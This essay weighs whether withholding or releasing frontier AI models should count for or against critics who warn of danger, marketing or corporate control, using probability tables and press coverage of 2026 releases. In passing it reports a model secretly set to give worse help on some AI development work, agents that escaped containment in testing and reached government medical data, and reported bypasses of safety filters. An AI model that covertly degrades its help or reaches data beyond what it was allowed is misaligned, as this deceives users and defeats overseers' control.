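If withholding a model counts in favour of the people who warned of danger, releasing one that does no harm should count against them. Critics say that researchers raised the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 and over later models, that nothing terrible happened, and that the public should therefore ignore the next alarm.

In an essay read aloud on SSC Podcast, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied with a story about an untested drug. A doctor warns some people not to take it because nobody knows whether it is safe. They take 100 mg and are fine. The doctor then warns against going any higher, and they take 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. They decide the doctor is a fraud, take 1,000 mg and die. Alexander concludes that the prediction "this will happen eventually, and it might happen now" has not failed if the event doesn't happen now.

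That is right, but it could excuse a doctor who never stops warning. One reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked how high a dose people would have to survive, and how many times, before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. Another replied that if you are 99% sure something will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely, the first quiet day should hardly change your confidence. After 990 quiet days, you should think the odds of it happening at all are about even.

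The same method works for AI models. Suppose someone is 90% sure that one of the next ten generations of models will be dangerous, and thinks each generation is equally likely to be the first dangerous one.

| Harmless generations so far | Chance that a dangerous one is still to come | Chance that the next one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

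After five harmless generations, this person should be less sure that danger will ever come but more worried about the next model. Critics are therefore right that harmless releases count as evidence, though Alexander is also right that they don't make the next model safe. This reasoning works only because the person set a limit of ten generations in advance, since someone who predicts danger without giving a deadline never has to admit a mistake.

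Probabilities are also much harder to find for AI than for ordinary life. The blog's readers discussed Fidel Castro, whose death people predicted for years before it happened. Anyone could check whether those predictions were reasonable by using actuarial tables, which show how likely a man of 90 is to die within a year, but nobody has such a table for AI.

*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as running up the hill for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one massacre. It also notes that the boy in the fable lied about seeing a wolf, whereas people now accuse anyone of "crying wolf" who openly worries about something that turns out fine. OpenAI did not lie in this way about GPT-2, since it said at the time that it was unsure whether withholding the model was right.

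Ruth, the cautious member of the release board, would withhold a model with a one-in-five chance of doing more harm than good. If she withheld ten such models, about eight would probably turn out to be harmless. A critic could list those eight as false alarms, but she had told everyone to expect about that many. Critics could test her estimates by checking whether about a fifth of the models she withholds prove dangerous, but she would have to publish her estimate each time and somebody would have to test the models afterwards. If someone gives warnings without probabilities, it is fair to judge the warnings by whether disaster followed.

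### A few firms in charge

People who warned about corporate control seem to have the easiest case. They predicted that a few companies would decide who could use the strongest models, and Anthropic then did so by drawing up a list of organisations that could use Mythos Preview.

Earlier critics' prediction that companies would control access to their models was almost bound to come true, because every company decides whether to sell its product. Their real fear was that companies would use this power to serve themselves and that nobody could make them stop. A company's decision to withhold a model is weak evidence of either.

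In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published in Stratechery in June 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that Anthropic "willfully validated some of its critics' worst fears". He was writing about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had set to give worse help with some AI development without telling the user. Critics had feared that a supplier might secretly alter a product its customers depended on, and Anthropic had shown that it was able and willing to do so. The quotation is misapplied when used against the withholding of Mythos Preview, because Thompson thought that model probably was better at attacking software and that its cautious rollout was justified.

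Thompson builds a much larger claim on this:

- Anthropic tried to stop its model from helping others build frontier models, so it thinks that nobody else should build them.
- In its dispute with the Pentagon, it insisted on the final say over how people use its own models.
- If only Anthropic should build the best AI and only Anthropic should control its use, then Anthropic thinks it should have the final say over AI in general.
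- Anthropic also expects AI to be able to do all economic work, so it effectively wants power over everything and everyone.

The argument's first step is its weakest. A company can refuse to help a competitor without thinking that the competitor should not exist, and Thompson says he doesn't begrudge Anthropic the refusal. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand, and it made them visible within days of the complaints. It said it was worried about speeding up developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic is still claiming to judge other companies' fitness, but that is a much narrower claim than wanting to control the world economy.

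Thompson's argument about motives is better. He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they are the people who take the danger seriously, and that this belief keeps leading them to policies that are also good for business. For example, Fable 5 came with a rule that Anthropic would keep data from all customers for 30 days, including businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the records for safety, to catch people bypassing the filters. It also said it would not train models on the data, but Thompson expects that it eventually will, because records of real work are so valuable for training.

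A policy that serves both safety and profit doesn't reveal which one the company cares about, so a better test is an arrangement that serves only one of them. Thompson notes that Anthropic could have stored the data with a third party, which would have let it investigate attacks while making it harder to train on the records. Accepting such an arrangement would be fairly good evidence that Anthropic's motive was safety. Access decisions offer a similar test. If a company admitted 90% of qualified security firms to its restricted programme, but only 30% of equally qualified firms that compete with it, the critics would have a strong case.

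Thompson also predicts that Anthropic will cite safety as the reason to restrict its general API and sell more of its models' abilities through products for particular kinds of work. This would bring the company closer to its users and make it harder for them to switch. The prediction is useful because it can be tested, and the public release of Claude Opus 5.5 is slight evidence against it. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1 on a cyber test.

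Jackson's criticism of corporate control doesn't depend on motives. He thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves some credit. But OpenAI has financial reasons to release its best model, has repeatedly failed to contain its agents during testing, and took weeks to tell Australian officials that those agents had accessed government medical data. Its competitors may be even less careful. The public was relying on one company's goodwill, and that isn't a good system, even though the company behaved well this time.

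This is the most convincing version of the complaint. No public official had to approve the decision, so the complaint would have been equally convincing if OpenAI had released the model. RedState's more hopeful reading depends on this one decision, which shows that a company can restrain itself but not that the next one will. RedState partly acknowledges this, saying there are obvious questions about what happens if a company misjudges a model or has lower standards.

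### Danger as a sales pitch

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, makes the marketing charge most bluntly in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He wrote the post in June 2026, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Two months earlier, the company had called Mythos too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, and its valuation had jumped. Then, just as customers were starting to limit their AI spending, the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release". He notes that three of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic.

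The overlap in people is real, but it is weak evidence of their motives. They might be repeating a trick that had won them publicity, but anyone honestly worried in 2019 would probably also be worried in 2026 by a model that could do far more. The rise in valuation shows that Anthropic benefited from the warning, which it could have done even if the warning was true. According to The Decoder, the developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted this time.

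Marcus would have a better case if the warning had cost Anthropic nothing. A company has a reason to withhold a harmless model if it gains more from the attention than it loses in sales, but not if it faces a heavy loss. Suppose withholding is so expensive that companies do it with only 5% of harmless models and 40% of dangerous ones. Even odds that a model is dangerous would then become 8 to 1 once it was withheld, instead of 2 to 1. Jackson uses this kind of argument to defend OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, when investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it lost more in sales by withholding Mythos Preview than it gained from the publicity.

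The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* examines whether the model was dangerous, which Marcus's post mostly doesn't do. Writing about a week after the announcement, Newport argued that Mythos Preview continued an old trend. He cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities researchers gave it, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. Anthropic had already credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and its announcement of Mythos Preview made nearly the same claim, with "thousands" in place of 500. The score on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which Newport considered a solid but incremental improvement.

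How large the improvement looks depends on the measure. The score rose by 16.5 points, which cut the share of tasks the model failed by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the number of working exploits rose from 2 to 181. Newport cites the objection that this test switched off some of the browser's usual protections. That is a fair reason to doubt that the attacks would have worked on real users, but it does little to explain why one model did so much better than the other under the same conditions.

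Newport also relied on reports that small, cheap models had found the same flaws. He listed a report from the head of Hugging Face and Fort's experiment at Aisle as separate findings. A reader objected that they were the same experiment, and that it had given the small models far more help than Mythos Preview had received. This mistake is easy to make on any side of the argument, because repeated reports of one result can look like independent findings.

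Some of the best evidence from the time came from people who weren't selling a model. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said the AI-written security reports he received had been so obviously wrong that he found them funny, until they suddenly became good about a month before he spoke. The Decoder presents this as independent support for Anthropic's warning, and it does show that AI had become much better at finding flaws. But Mythos Preview was still unavailable to the public when he received these reports, so they also support Newport's view that the change went beyond one model.

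Newport ends by advising readers to disregard almost everything AI companies claim until somebody independent has checked it. That is sensible, but it doesn't favour the marketing explanation, because an unchecked claim of danger might be true. A reader who follows his advice should go back to whatever they believed before the announcement. As Newport complained, withholding the model also makes the claim harder to check. A company that wants people to believe its warning therefore has a good reason to let outsiders test the model, including some it would not have chosen.

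### When release also seems to prove the point

Marcus treated the release of Fable 5 as proof that the danger had never been real. Thompson thought cynics could fairly ask why, if Mythos was so dangerous, Anthropic would sell a version of it at all, and why it would resist a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

Anthropic could defend the sale by saying that the product was a different one, with filters that passed risky requests to an older model. It could answer the point about the government by saying that it wanted officials to be able to block dangerous models through a fair process, and that the June directive was not a fair process. Thompson himself considered Anthropic's behaviour quite understandable.

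Each group of critics can claim support whichever way the company decides.

| Critics' claim | If the company withholds the model | If it releases the model after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | The company admits it | The company knows the danger and sells it anyway |
| A few firms have too much control | The company picks who gets access | The company sets the date, the price and the limits |
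| Danger is marketing | The company wants attention | The model was never dangerous |

Withholding a model and releasing it can't both be evidence for the same claim about it, so anyone who would have felt vindicated by either decision has learned nothing from the one the company made. In the example of 200 models, learning that a model was withheld raises the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to 67%, so learning that it was released must lower that chance, in this case to 36%.

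Marcus is partly right about releases that follow a period of withholding. Of the 90 withheld models, 60 are dangerous. Suppose that companies later release, with filters, half of the dangerous models and 60% of the 30 harmless ones. That makes 30 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so the chance that a released model was dangerous without its filters falls from 67% to about 63%. The release of Fable 5 should lower the estimated chance of danger by roughly that much. Marcus would have had much better evidence if Anthropic had sold the model without filters. Suppose that companies release 5% of the dangerous withheld models and 30% of the harmless ones without filters. That makes 3 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so the chance of danger would drop to 25%.

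### Whether vindicating critics is a reason to release

Some people even argue that companies should not withhold access because doing so satisfies critics. They say a company that restricts its model gives its opponents an argument, loses the public's trust and encourages the government to take control.

The objection that restricting a model gives AI's critics an argument does not by itself justify releasing it. If a release board found that its model could break into hospital networks, it would be absurd to publish the model just because restricting it would please people who have always called AI dangerous. Their pleasure has no effect on how many hospitals get attacked. The board would also please some critics either way, since releasing the model would please different ones.

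Withholding access can also do harm by reducing trust in the company. If people conclude that it exaggerates the danger, they may ignore its next warning, and maintainers may be slower to act on the flaws it reports. Any assessment of withholding should include this harm, along with lost sales and unrepaired software.

It can even change the answer. In an earlier example, a board had an 80% chance that its model was safe. Publishing the weights at once was worth +20, hosting the model was worth +70, and waiting six months was worth +72. Suppose that if the wait proves needless, people become ten percentage points less likely to heed the company's next warning. That warning has a 20% chance of being right, and heeding it would then prevent 300 points of harm. The expected cost is

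0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 300 = 4.8 points.

Waiting is now worth 67.2, so hosting becomes the better choice. Publishing the weights is still worth far less, and a release that ended in disaster would also destroy trust. In this example, trust is a reason to choose a milder restriction but not to abandon restriction altogether.

A board deciding whether to withhold a model should consider only the trust that its decision would affect. Some people will call any warning a stunt whatever the company does, so their disbelief shouldn't influence the choice. The company can often keep other people's trust without releasing the model, by saying how unsure it is, publishing its tests and explaining what would end the restriction. Releasing the model only to look confident would be worse, because it would encourage people to trust a judgement that the company doesn't hold.

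The fear of inviting control has some basis. A company that announces a dangerous ability gives officials a reason to step in. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that regulators and the financial industry were still reacting to the decision more than a week later. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organisations at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want such control to become normal.

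It is much less clear that withholding caused any of this. The June directive against Anthropic followed a reported bypass of a model that was already on sale, and the government would have had the same reason to worry if Anthropic had withheld nothing. Thompson expected a clash with the government whatever Anthropic announced, because if one model wasn't powerful enough to alarm officials, a later one would be. Restraint can also help a company keep control. RedState, for example, used the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to suggest that companies can police themselves. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump who thinks the warnings are becoming a panic, has also said companies should manage the risks themselves, according to CBS News.

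Government control is not always harmful. If a model really could shut down hospitals, an official with clear legal authority and good evidence might make a better decision than the company. A board should therefore count the harm it expects from a badly designed or politically motivated order, but not the mere loss of its freedom to decide.
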